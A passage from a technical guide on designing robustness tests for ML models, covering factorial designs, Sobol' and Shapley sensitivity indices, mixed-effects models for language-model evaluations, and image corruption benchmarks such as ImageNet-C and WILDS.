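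Balanced training data generally gave the best results, as measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random member of a class a higher score than a random non-member. On test data with equal shares of each class, XGBoost's AUC was 0.13 higher on average, but the difference depended heavily on the training mixture. XGBoost's advantage, as estimated from the fitted model, was 0.21 to 0.25 when nearly all the training data came from class 1 and disappeared when nearly all of it came from class 3. An experiment using only the class 3 mixture would have given no reason to prefer XGBoost.

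The choice of dataset had no detectable effect on average either, because it helped with some mixtures and hurt with others. Another weakness of the algorithm comparison is that the neural network received a full table of measurements for each pair of genes, while XGBoost received only a summary, so the difference in their results may come partly from the inputs.

### Choosing a design

A tester can choose a design in the following order. The numbers are rough guides.

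1. Count the factors, estimate the cost of a run, and work out how many runs the budget allows, including repeats to measure the noise floor. List the interactions that seem likely from physics or past failures, and exclude impossible combinations.
2. With up to five on/off factors, run the full factorial, which needs at most 32 runs. If even that costs too much, for example because each run needs a test track, use a fraction that keeps the likely interactions separate from the individual effects.
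3. With more than about 15 factors, screen them first. Morris screening is safer if interactions seem likely. An orthogonal array is cheaper if they don't. Screening 20 factors along ten Morris paths takes 210 runs, and if four factors turn out to matter, a full factorial of those takes only 16 more.
4. With a number of factors in between, decide whether the aim is to measure effects or to find failures. Use a fractional factorial to measure effects and a covering array to find failures, covering triples if three factors might combine. If so many changes at once would make the inputs unrecognisable, test single factors and pairs instead.
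5. If the important factors are continuous, use a Latin hypercube or quasi-random design with at least ten runs per factor, and check any emulator against runs that it was not fitted to.
6. To compare versions of the model, cross them with the chosen set of conditions.
7. Run the combinations in random order, and keep perhaps a quarter of the budget for follow-up. When a combination fails, return its factors to normal one at a time and test again. If the detector fails with six factors switched on, six more runs show which of them the failure depends on. If no single change removes the failure, more than one combination may be causing it, and the tester has to switch factors off in groups.

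## Tracing the variation in output to its causes

After the runs, the tester has a score for each combination of conditions and needs to know how much of the variation each factor causes. The usual method divides the variance of the output among the factors and their interactions. The division depends on how often each condition occurs, so the tester needs the frequencies from the factor table as well as the scores.

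### Dividing the variance

The pedestrian detector misses 4% of pedestrians in normal light, 5% with blur, 6% in low light and 17% with both. If we assume for now that the four conditions are equally common, the average miss rate is 8%. The rate is 11.5% in low light and 4.5% in normal light, or 3.5 points above and below that average. It is 3 points above average with blur and 3 points below without it. Adding these effects to the average gives estimates that are each 2.5 points off the actual miss rates, and this difference is the interaction between low light and blur.

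| | Average | Light | Blur | Interaction | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, sharp | 8 | −3.5 | −3 | +2.5 | 4 |
| Normal light, blurred | 8 | −3.5 | +3 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Low light, sharp | 8 | +3.5 | −3 | −2.5 | 6 |
| Low light, blurred | 8 | +3.5 | +3 | +2.5 | 17 |

In symbols, with *u*₁ for light and *u*₂ for blur,

*y* = *m* + *g*₁(*u*₁) + *g*₂(*u*₂) + *g*₁₂(*u*₁, *u*₂)

where *m* is the overall average, *g*₁ is the average output at a given light level minus *m*, *g*₂ is the same for blur, and *g*₁₂ is whatever is left. Francom and Nachtsheim turn this into a formula for the variance in four steps: square both sides, subtract *m*², take the average over all conditions, and use the fact that a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Squaring also produces products of different terms, such as light times blur, but these average to zero if the factors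 are independent. That leaves

Var(*y*) = 3.5² + 3² + 2.5² = 12.25 + 9 + 6.25 = 27.5

With more factors, the formula has a term for each factor, each pair, each triple and so on. Dividing every term by the total variance gives the Sobol' indices. The first-order index of factor *i* is its share on its own:

*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*y* | *uᵢ*]) / Var(*y*)

Here E[*y* | *uᵢ*] is the average output at a given value of *uᵢ*. The total index adds every interaction that involves the factor:

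*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*y* | all factors except *uᵢ*)] / Var(*y*)

A factor's total index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other factor is known. A tester can ignore a factor whose total index is near zero. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the factor matters mainly in combination with others. Total indices can add up to more than 1, because each interaction counts once for every factor in it.

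In practice, low light and blur are less common than normal light and sharp images. Suppose low light occurs on 10% of drives and blur on 5%, independently of each other.

| | All four conditions equally common | Low light 10%, blur 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 27.5 | 1.18 |
| Light, first-order | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Blur, first-order | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Interaction | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Light, total | 0.67 | 0.84 |
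| Blur, total | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The detector and its four miss rates are the same in both columns, but blur's own share has halved and the interaction now accounts for more than a third of the variance. A Sobol' index therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and a supplier who reports one should also report the assumed frequencies.

The first-order index can also mislead engineers about what a repair would achieve. Eliminating blur would reduce the variance from 1.18 to 0.36, or by 69%, although blur's index of 0.16 suggests a reduction of only 16%. The index is lower because it averages over the values at which blur could be fixed, including permanent blur, which would increase the variance. To predict the effect of a specific repair, it is better to recalculate the variance with that repair in place.

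### Estimating the indices by sampling

For two on/off factors, the tester can work out the indices from the full table. For ten factors, some of them continuous, the tester has to estimate them from a sample. Venton and Wright describe the standard estimator, which works as follows for *k* independent factors:

1. Draw *N* random combinations of settings from the factors' distributions and write them as the rows of a table *A*, with one column per factor. Draw another *N* for a second table, *B*.
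2. For each factor *i*, copy *A* and replace column *i* with the same column from *B*. Call the result *A*⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. Estimate the factor's own variance as (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*B*) [*f*(*A*⁽ⁱ⁾) − *f*(*A*)], summing over the rows.
5. Estimate its variance including interactions as (1/2*N*) Σ [*f*(*A*) − *f*(*A*⁽ⁱ⁾)]².
6. Divide both by the variance of the outputs.

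Suppose one row of *A* has normal light and a sharp image (4%), and the same row of *B* has low light and a blurred image (17%). Taking the light from *B* and the blur from *A* gives low light and a sharp image (6%). This row adds 17 × (6 − 4) = 34 to the sum in step 4 and (4 − 6)² = 4 to the sum in step 5. If all four conditions are equally common, the estimates approach 12.25 and 18.5 as *N* grows, which correspond to the indices of 0.45 and 0.67. In step 5, the two rows differ only in light, so light must cause any difference between their outputs. In step 4, the rows from *B* and *A*⁽ⁱ⁾ share only their light, so any tendency for their outputs to rise and fall together must come from light alone.

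The method takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs. With ten factors and *N* = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs, or 83 days at ten minutes each. Venton and Wright recommend plotting the indices against the sample size to check that they have settled. In their example, a model of the heart's electrical signals with 14 inputs, the total indices settled at sample sizes above about 700. Estimates from small samples can be negative or greater than 1. Some analysts replace these with 0 or 1, but Venton and Wright advise against it, because an out-of-range estimate means that the sample is too small and doesn't indicate where the estimate will settle.

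If an AI model gives different outputs for the same input, the squared differences in step 5 include this noise, which inflates every total index. A tester can measure the inflation by adding a dummy factor that changes nothing, such as an unused label. The dummy factor's total index should be zero, so any value clearly above zero comes from noise.

### Surrogate models

If 12,000 runs are too many, the tester can apply the estimator to an emulator, also called a surrogate model. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest a Gaussian process when runs are scarce, and methods based on trees or splines when there are 100 to 1,000 runs per factor. A Gaussian process predicts a new output from the outputs at nearby settings. For their material-stress formula, direct sampling became more accurate than the emulator only with tens of thousands of runs.

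A surrogate adds uncertainty and assumptions, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. The indices describe the surrogate, so if it smooths over a sudden failure, the analysis will miss it. The tester should therefore report how much of the model's variance the surrogate fails to reproduce.

Polynomial chaos is a kind of surrogate that gives the Sobol' indices with almost no extra computation. It writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the factors, chosen so that the product of any two different ones averages to zero under the factors' distributions. The variance is then a sum of squared coefficients, each multiplied by a known constant. The decomposition of the detector's table is a small example. If *l* and *b* equal +1 for low light and blur and −1 otherwise, the miss rate is 8 + 3.5*l* + 3*b* + 2.5*lb*, and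 squaring the last three coefficients gives the three parts of the variance.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two classifiers for factory inspection. One is a neural network that sorts photographs of welds into six classes, such as a good weld or a burn-through. The researchers varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph in 1,000 combinations. Tilt had a first-order index of 0.37, brightness 0.17 and rotation 0.11. The other 35% of the variance came from interactions, nearly half of it from the interaction between brightness and tilt.

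The other classifier checks brand emblems on cars in BMW's plants. To test it, Bahr and colleagues physically changed the lighting and rotated the emblem, and took 100 photographs. Rotation accounted for 0.37 of the variance, brightness for 0.23 and their interaction for 0.40, so testing the two factors separately would have missed the largest component.

However, the ranges were very wide. The emblem turned through a full circle, and the brightness of the weld photograph ranged from black to double its normal value. The weld results also come from a single photograph, so another weld might give a different ranking. The researchers analysed the log-odds of the predicted class, because a polynomial can take values outside a probability's range of 0 to 1. On the log-odds scale, a change from 99% to 99.99% is nearly six times as large as a change from 40% to 60%, although only the second is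 likely to change the decision. A factor can therefore have a high index without causing any errors.

### Thousands of inputs and recorded data

The standard estimator is impractical for models with thousands of inputs, and it can't be used when nobody can set those inputs. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, faced both problems with analog neural networks, which compute with physical quantities such as electric currents. With 10,000 inputs and *N* = 1,000, the standard estimator needs about ten million runs. Estimators that work from existing data need only the 1,000 runs.

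To estimate one factor's index from existing data, the analyst sorts the runs into bins by the value of that factor, calculates the variance of the output within each bin, and averages these variances, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The factor can't explain the variance within a narrow bin, because it hardly changes there. The first-order index is therefore approximately

*Sᵢ* ≈ 1 − (average variance within bins) / Var(*y*)

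The method uses the same runs for every factor. Portone and colleagues added a streaming version that keeps running totals for each bin and discards each batch of data after use, so the computer never has to hold the whole dataset in memory.

They also found that the usual choice of bins, each with the same number of runs, can bias the estimates considerably even in large samples. One likely reason is that such bins are wide where data are sparse, so the factor still varies within them. With thousands of inputs, random errors in tiny indices can push the sum of the indices far above its theoretical limit of 1, so the researchers developed a rule for discarding indices that are indistinguishable from zero. Their method estimates only first-order indices, because total indices need far more data.

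A car manufacturer could use this approach on driving records, in which nobody controlled the fog or the light. But factors in these records are often correlated.

### Correlated factors and Shapley effects

Cameras often use longer exposures in the dark, which makes blur more likely. Suppose that low light still occurs on 10% of drives and blur on 5%, but that 40% of low-light drives now have blur. The results change as follows.

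| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.18 | 6.59 |
| Light, first-order | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Blur, first-order | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Light, total | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Blur, total | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Light, Shapley effect | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Blur, Shapley effect | 0.34 | 0.62 |

In the correlated column, the first-order indices add up to 1.35, and each is larger than the corresponding total index, which would include it if the inputs were independent. The numbers are correct, but they can no longer be read as shares of the output variance. Four out of five blurred images are now also dark, so blur partly predicts the light level. Blur's first-order index includes the effect of light that blur predicts, while its total index excludes it.

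The standard estimator would not produce these numbers, because it combines columns from *A* and *B* as if the factors were independent.

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) calculated first-order indices for language models that judge credit applicants. They converted 1,000 real applicant profiles from a German dataset into text, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk, and recorded the probability of "bad". Credit history, length of employment and checking account were the three most influential variables in every model. Credit history had an index of 0.24 in one general-purpose model and 0.66 in a model adapted for finance.

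A model should respond to these variables, so high indices are not a fault here. The researchers used the indices to check whether adding information about gender changed what the models relied on. Stating the applicant's gender changed the leading indices by at most 0.02. Adding a first name changed them by up to 0.07, with the largest change in one model's index for the checking account, which rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

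Cyberey and colleagues caution that some variables, such as age and housing, are correlated. Their results show signs of this, because the five largest first-order indices add up to 1.15 for the finance model and to more than 1 for two of the others. Estimation error may contribute too. Either way, credit history's index of 0.66 doesn't mean it causes 66% of the variation.

Estimation error, as well as correlation between inputs, can make a first-order index larger than the total index. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a study of a score for how efficiently organisations use language models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 but a total index of only 0.48 for one input. The paper attributes this to the input's correlation of −0.30 with another input, but it also states that its estimator samples each input independently. Under independent sampling, the true first-order index can't exceed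 the total, so estimation error seems a more likely explanation.

Shapley effects, which come from a method for sharing the winnings of a game among cooperating players, always add up to 1. To calculate them, the analyst adds the factors one at a time, notes how much each increases the explained variance, and averages these increases over every possible order. With two factors, each one's Shapley effect is the average of its first-order and total indices, so light's effect in the correlated example is (0.56 + 0.21)/2 = 0.38. Francom and Nachtsheim note that when factors are independent, a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices, because the method divides each interaction equally among the factors involved.

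The calculation covers every subset of the factors, or 1,024 for ten factors and about a million for twenty. Many machine-learning engineers know Shapley values from SHAP, a program that explains individual predictions by dividing up the prediction for one input. Shapley effects instead divide up the variance over all conditions.

A Shapley effect does not establish a cause. Suppose rain makes the detector worse and drivers turn on the wipers when it rains. Part of the variation is then attributed to the wipers, even if they have no effect on the detector, because their state predicts the rain. To find out what to fix, engineers should vary the factors independently in controlled runs and weight the results by how often each combination occurs in use.

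### Test items, wordings and repeated runs

Tests of language models often involve factors that are lists of examples, such as 1,000 questions and five ways of wording the instructions. The tester usually cares less about these particular questions and wordings than about the larger population they represent. A mixed-effects model is designed for this. For question *i*, wording *j* and run *r*, the score is

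*yᵢⱼᵣ* = *μ* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *dᵢⱼ* + *eᵢⱼᵣ*

Here *μ* is the average score, *aᵢ* is the effect of the question's difficulty, and *bⱼ* is the general effect of the wording. The interaction *dᵢⱼ* is the extra effect of that wording on that question, and *eᵢⱼᵣ* is the variation between repeated runs. The model treats the last four terms as random effects, meaning draws from distributions with an average of zero, and estimates the variance of each distribution.

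These models are called "mixed" because they also include fixed effects, for settings whose particular effects the tester wants to measure. For example, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses fixed effects for the symbols that label and separate the answer options in questions about images, and a random effect for each combination of model and dataset.

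To separate all four sources of variance, the tester has to try every wording on every question at least twice. With only one run each, the tester can't separate the interaction between wording and question from run-to-run variation. If each question has its own variants, as with random typing errors, the tester can't separate the wording's general effect from its interaction with the question. Romanou and colleagues use a nested model of this kind, so their figure for the effect of prompts combines the general effect and the interaction.

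The variances also show how to improve the test. With *n* questions, *m* wordings and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

*σ*²ₐ/*n* + *σ*²_b/*m* + *σ*²_d/(*nm*) + *σ*²ₑ/(*nmR*)

A factor with a tiny share of the variance of a single answer can still be the main source of uncertainty in the overall score. Suppose the variances are 0.06 for questions, 0.0004 for wordings, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.02 for runs. Wording accounts for less than half a percent of the variance of a single answer. But with 1,000 questions, one wording and one run, it accounts for nearly 80% of the variance of the average, because the effects of individual questions mostly cancel out. Using 10,000 questions reduces the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.0. Using five wordings with the original 1,000 questions reduces it to 1.2.

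Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used a mixed-effects model to divide the variance in language models' safety judgments among its sources. Three models each classified 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 classifications. The interaction between response and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, because the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Another language model had written the five wordings as paraphrases, so wording might matter more if people wrote them.

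The 43.9% also depends on the statistical model and the choice of judges. Messing obtained it by treating each classification as a number, 0 or 1. When a second statistical model used log-odds instead, the share rose to 87%. The judges called 94% of the responses safe, and probabilities that close to 100% have little room to vary, whereas log-odds do. In a separate check with different trios of judges, the share ranged from 24% to 61%.

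Variance estimates for factors with only a few levels can be nearly useless. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated data, estimates the variance among three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A tester who can test only three wordings would do better to report the three results separately.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of these models for right-or-wrong answers in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, they applied it to 22 language models on three sets of questions. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table problems gave more consistent results on each question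 but varied more from one question to another. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for the logic questions. The mixed-effects models also gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data.

Analysts can easily mislabel one source of variation as another. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of the stability of reasoning systems' results, reports that repeated runs account for only about 1% of the variance and that about a quarter remains unexplained. The 1% seems to cover only differences between runs' average scores. If a system gets one question right and another wrong in the first run, and the reverse in the second, its average doesn't change, so that variation probably ends up in the unexplained quarter.

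Adding questions helps little when a test covers too few values of another factor. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of AI agents, in which a language model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Most models had been tested with only a few scaffolds, and some models did better with one scaffold than with another. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

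### Variance and harm

A rare but severe failure can account for much of the variance, because squaring gives large deviations extra weight. If low light and blur are independent, they occur together on one drive in 200, yet that condition contributes 68% of the detector's variance of 1.18. One objection to all these methods, that variance does not measure harm because such failures add little to it, is therefore only partly right.

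The objection does hold for much rarer failures. Suppose ice completely covers the lens on one trip in a million, so the detector misses everyone. This contributes less than 1% of the variance. *The Token Efficiency Index* mentions a common threshold of 0.05 for total indices, below which analysts treat a factor as unimportant, and ice would fall far below it. But in a fleet that makes a million trips a day, one car a day would be unable to detect pedestrians. Engineers should keep such a factor on the list because of its consequences, even if its index is low.

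Variance also treats an unusually good result the same as an unusually bad one. One remedy is to analyse failures instead of the miss rate. With a limit of 15%, the detector fails only when low light and blur occur together. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the frequencies are again 10% and 5%, the first-order indices are 0.05 for light and 0.10 for blur, and the interaction accounts for 0.86. These indices describe the problem much better, because neither factor causes a failure alone. However, estimating them for rare failures takes many runs, because most runs produce a 0 and provide little information.

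Other measures compare whole distributions. The δ index, which Venton and Wright describe, measures how much the output's distribution changes when the analyst learns a factor's value. It is half the area between the distribution curves before and after, averaged over the factor's values, and ranges from 0 to 1. PAWN, named after its developers, Pianosi and Wagener, uses cumulative distributions, which show the probability that the output is at or below each value. It finds the largest gap between the two curves for each value of the factor, then takes the average, median or maximum of those gaps.

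These indices can detect changes in a distribution's shape that leave the variance the same, but they don't measure severity. For the detector, δ is 0.18 for light and about 0.10 for blur. If the miss rate in the worst condition rose from 17% to 90%, neither δ nor PAWN would change, because both depend on how often the results occur and not on how far apart they are. PAWN also depends heavily on whether it uses the average gap or the maximum, which are 0.18 and 0.90 for light.

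To measure severity, the tester can average the miss rate over the worst 1% of drives, which banks call expected shortfall, and recalculate it with one factor removed. Half of the detector's worst 1% of drives have both low light and blur, the other half have low light alone, and their average miss rate is 11.5%. Eliminating blur would reduce this average to 6%, but would reduce the miss rate over all drives only from 4.3% to 4.2%.

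## Testing image, sensor and tabular models

The methods described so far work for any model whose inputs a tester can change, but which changes are realistic depends on the kind of data. Fog hides distant pedestrians more than near ones, electrical interference repeats at mains frequency, and changing a loan applicant's income should also change every figure calculated from it.

### How a corruption test for images works

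Most corruption tests for images follow the design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its test, ImageNet-C, uses software to corrupt the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The 15 types of corruption fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on these 15 types, but they can use four extra ones to tune a model.

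Some effects are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption *c*, with *E* the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ *E*(network, *s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. In the following example for one corruption, the error rates for undamaged photographs are real and the others are invented.

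| | Undamaged | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 42% | 52% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 316 |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

The corruption error is 316/395, or 80%, so ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet, but it also makes far fewer on undamaged images. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's undamaged error rate at each severity, which gives (316 − 119.5)/(395 − 217.5), or 111%. By this measure, ResNet-50 loses more accuracy to the damage than AlexNet does. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's real averages were 76.7% for corruption error and 105.0% for relative corruption error, so most of its apparent gain in robustness came from being better at classifying undamaged images.

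The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of how often each one occurs. A camera in a heated warehouse, for example, will never be exposed to frost. A tester with a factor table should therefore weight the results by the frequencies in the table. The severity levels also have no physical unit, so a car maker can't tell from a pass at "fog, severity 3" what visibility the network can handle.

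### Current vision and vision-language models

Recent models have made ImageNet-C less useful for research. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets collected from the web already contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. To test models on something new, they invented six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles that each show an unrelated picture of a similar colour. One large network correctly sorted 99.8% of undamaged photographs into 16 categories, but only 45.2% of these mosaics and 24.6% of photographs with patches of other pictures pasted over them. Training on the distortions raised the two lower scores to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the damaged pictures still contained much of the necessary information. The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most distortions.

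Someone approving a product has less reason to worry that the training data included the test conditions. If a pedestrian detector copes with fog because its training set was full of fog, the training has worked. Artificial distortions such as mosaics, which no car camera will produce, are more informative about factors that nobody listed for testing.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have weaknesses that are hard to predict from how damaged an image looks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 49 kinds of change, most at three severities, for 133 settings in all. On a set of questions called MMBench, a strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Resizing the image badly caused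 the largest losses, up to 34 points. In many products the operator's own software resizes the images, so the operator controls this factor and it may be easy to fix.

Glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high. Small reversals in results like these may be due to chance, because a result can depend on one random draw and on the choice of 869 questions. Saxena and colleagues argue that such reversals show the models' true behaviour, because fixed random seeds make each result repeatable, but repeating a result with the same seed and questions doesn't show that it would hold with others. Some of the other losses may not be failures. Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9. The answer key stayed the same in both tests, even though mirroring an image changes the correct answer to any question about left and right.

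As a control, the study also tested the models on the same questions without the images. On MMBench the images added 46.7 points on average, but on a harder set, MMMU-Pro, they added only 11.9. One small model scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with images and 24.4% without. Damaging the images raised its average score by about half a point. The model hardly used the images, but someone who saw only that half-point change might call it robust.

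A detector's summary score can understate the errors that matter most. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors on simulated scenes, each in clear and bad weather. Snow lowered mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, by 8.1 points, and fog lowered it by 6.2. The share of drones missed rose by about twice as much, 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, while the share of false alarms among detections hardly changed. Test results for a pedestrian detector should therefore report misses separately.

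*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out that separate limits for fog and rain don't show which mixtures of the two a detector can handle. Testing each kind of weather alone therefore leaves the same gap described earlier for fog and dirt.

### Synthetic damage and real conditions

Testers use synthetic weather partly because they can't control the density of real fog, as *FogDrive* (2026) notes. Real test sets are also small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If each image showed one pedestrian and a detector found 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 61% to 79%.

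The best-known evidence against synthetic tests comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, some with artificial damage and some with unaltered photographs from other sources. For each model they calculated effective robustness, its accuracy in the changed condition beyond what its normal accuracy would predict. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the original method. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and the gains were small. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

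Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They scored each network on photographs altered with ImageNet-C's effects at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

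| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The two studies are compatible because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better network tends to score higher on everything. Taori and colleagues removed that effect before looking for a correlation. Taori's natural test set also wasn't a collection of bad-weather images, so it is a poor check on whether synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow. A manufacturer that only wants to choose the best of several networks can get some help from the average synthetic score. It should not rely on synthetic fog alone, which predicted performance in real fog less well than synthetic frost did.

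Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would not show how large the drop will be in real conditions. Every network could lose 5 points in synthetic fog and 20 in real fog without changing the ranking. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), one method of drawing rain lowered scores far below those on real rainy photographs because its streaks were unrealistically extreme, while two others left scores close to those in clear weather. A supplier could therefore make the same network pass or fail by choosing a different method.

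Fog shows why the imitations differ. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) separates effects designed simply to stress a model from those based on physics. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture. Physical simulations commonly use Koschmieder's law:

*I* = *J*e^(−*βd*) + *A*(1 − e^(−*βd*))

Here *J* is the colour of an object without fog, *A* is the colour of the fog, *d* is the distance, *β* is the density of the fog and *I* is the colour that reaches the camera. At a visibility of 100 m, *β* is about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 10 m away keeps 74% of their contrast with the fog, but one 50 m away keeps only 22%. A uniform haze that reduced contrast by 26% across the whole image would be about right for the near pedestrian but would make the far one much too easy to detect.

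Comparing the synthetic images with real ones is a partial remedy. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for networks that count people in crowds, requires its synthetic rain and snow images to score between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs on a few measures of appearance. It also cautions that this doesn't show whether the networks would rank the same in real weather. Comparing error rates on synthetic and real images is better, even with only a hundred or so real photographs. A reviewer of an image test should look for this comparison first, because without it the result may reflect how the software generates fog more than how real fog affects the model.

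### Predicting accuracy at a new site

Many natural changes have no obvious synthetic version. A new hospital stains its tissue slides differently, for example. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with changes of this kind. Four of them show the range:

| Task | Measure | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
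| Identifying animals in photographs from new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Average accuracy, then accuracy for the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

A lower score at a new site can mean that the cases there are harder, which no training could fix. Koh and colleagues checked for this in the satellite images by training a second model on a mixture of earlier and later images. The 48.6% is that model's score on later images, so the later images can't be too hard in themselves. The tumour figures compare slides from different hospitals, so some of that gap could come from harder slides.

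Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially, so these drops are not typical of natural change in general. Their appendix lists several datasets they left out because performance did not fall much, including a set of driving images from different locations.

Collecting labelled data at every new site is expensive, so it would help if a model's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data. On a suitably stretched scale, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For the satellite images, the line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. Accuracy was usually lower on the changed data, but by a predictable amount.

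The tumour slides were an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

More recent work has found further exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse when the training data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label by relying on irrelevant details, which does little harm until those details change. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) looked at data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and correct answer changes after training. Worst-group accuracy before the change did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it, although this result comes from only five training runs. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested such models with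 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks and found that accuracy and robustness were only weakly related.

Researchers have also developed methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, often from its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared many of these methods and found that they all failed on many datasets. They did especially badly when the mix of groups changed, and many ranked the models in roughly the wrong order. For example, some face classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women and labelled blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

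The straight-line pattern is therefore useful for deciding which models to try first, but it does not replace data from the new site. With only 200 independent labelled slides from the new hospital, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that has failed there from one that still gets 95% right.

### Sensor and speech data

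For a signal recorded over time, such as a heart trace, testers usually add interference at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. In its ordinary engineering sense, which differs from Taguchi's, this compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(*P*_signal / *P*_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. The ratio measures only the amount of noise, but the kind matters just as much. Heart recordings pick up hum from the mains at 50 or 60 cycles per second, slow drift as the patient breathes, and bursts from muscles or a loose electrode. A crude test instead adds an independent random number to every sample. Software that averages 100 samples reduces this random noise by a factor of ten but leaves slow drift almost unchanged. A test with random noise and a test with drift could therefore give opposite results at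 the same signal-to-noise ratio.

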